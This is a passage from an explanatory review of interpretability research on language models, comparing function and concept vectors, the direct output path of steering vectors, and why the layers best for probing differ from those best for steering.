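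To get the vectors that grouped by relation, called concept vectors, the researchers compared each head's outputs for all pairs of prompts and picked the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation. They did not use the answers to choose the heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average cosine similarity between prompts of the same format type was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice.

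The two sets of heads were in similar layers but overlapped little. Their top five heads didn't overlap in any of the four models, and their top twenty shared at most four. A layer-wise profile could therefore show both kinds of vector at the same depth, although one depends strongly on format and the other much less.

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues steered the models on ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of English opposites with translations into French. One prompt ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49% probability to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when they added a vector for "opposite" from each format.

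| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector works best when the formats match. Otherwise, it also promotes the format of the prompts it came from. The concept vector promotes the same answer each time. This example is favourable because the researchers chose the steering strength and the number of heads using prompts about opposites. Across relations, concept vectors usually had smaller effects but were more consistent. The function vectors' language signal was quite general, since vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

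Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, while function vectors can introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues propose either that concept heads detect a relation and function heads carry it out, or that concept heads are a largely unused backup. In the earlier study, concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly, which fits either explanation.

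The researchers also inserted head outputs from one format into prompts of another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open English question by up to 0.23, even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly at right angles. So a swap can work across formats without a shared direction, because later layers may respond to several directions in the same way. Showing that a text and its paraphrase or translation share a direction therefore requires comparing their vectors directly, in addition to a successful swap.

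### Does steering just make certain words likelier?

A steering vector can affect the output even if no later layer responds to it. The vector stays in the residual stream and reaches the output matrix, which holds a vector u(w) for every token w. Leaving aside the final rescaling, this changes the token's score by

α · (u(w) · d̂)

If the result is 2 for "happy" and 0 for all other tokens, the odds of "happy" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 2% becomes about 13%. The model will write "happy" more often, although the vector has not changed how any layer processes the story.

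This direct path may explain much of why steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the output matrix to activations from intermediate layers and measured how often the right answer already ranked first. Across 24 simple concepts, the highest such accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. By contrast, a trained probe in Gemma-2-2B classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

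Billa used tasks with one-token answers and measured success by the probability of that token, which favours directions that point towards particular words. Arad and colleagues counted how often the steered text contained the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. A feature that led the model to describe joy without those tokens would count as a failure. Both studies are better evidence about control over a model's wording than about whether a direction acts as a concept.

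A researcher can isolate the direct path by steering the model while holding the outputs of all later layers at their unsteered values. Any effect that disappears must have depended on those layers. The researcher can also look for effects that boosting a fixed set of words couldn't produce. When Opiełka and colleagues took concept vectors from English prompts and added them to Spanish ones, the models favoured the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). A constant push towards English words can't explain this. Changes in a model's behaviour, like those Sofroniew and colleagues produced with emotion vectors, are also harder to explain by a few words becoming more likely.

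### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

If reading and steering test different things, they can also work best at different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on emotions in sound and images worked best on text at layer 27. Steering towards joy worked best at layer 20, based on how a separate classifier scored the resulting texts.

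| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| 18 | +0.15 | 0.00 to 0.31 |
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering is about 26 times weaker at the best layer for reading, but this figure compares one layer with four. The ratio between single layers is about 7, and both effects are uncertain. The best layer for reading, layer 27, is also the model's last, so a vector added there can affect the output only directly, not through later layers. In one of the other two models, the best layer for reading instead came before the best layer for steering.

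Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found an even larger gap. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations between people with four levels of expertise, from school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. Just before the model's next turn, a probe at layer 8 could identify the other speaker's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 32% for a classifier based on surface features and 25% for guessing. By layer 40 of 80, the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

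Okamoto and Sarti then inserted the difference between two conversations at one layer and measured how far the output of a probe at the last layer moved towards the inserted level, where 1 means it reached that level. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. They conclude that the model represents expertise in early layers but begins to use it only around the middle layers.

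Another possible explanation is that the earlier turns still contained the original speaker's expertise, if the experiment changed only the position before the reply, as the setup suggests. Attention after layer 8 could then bring that expertise back and override the change. Late changes should have large effects whatever the activation encodes. Scott and colleagues' swaps between two uses of a word showed this pattern, although in Llama-3.2-3B the swaps already had a substantial influence before the final layers. Inserting only the component along the expertise direction, at all positions, would better test when the model uses expertise.

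The order can also be reversed. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) studied how models represent the sizes of numbers when comparing them. Changing the size direction affected the comparisons in early layers but not in late ones, although late layers still arranged numbers in an orderly way. The early effect was small, a change of 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of 78.6%. The paper also notes that late layers might use size in a form that a change along one direction can't reach, so the lack of an effect there doesn't prove that they ignore size.
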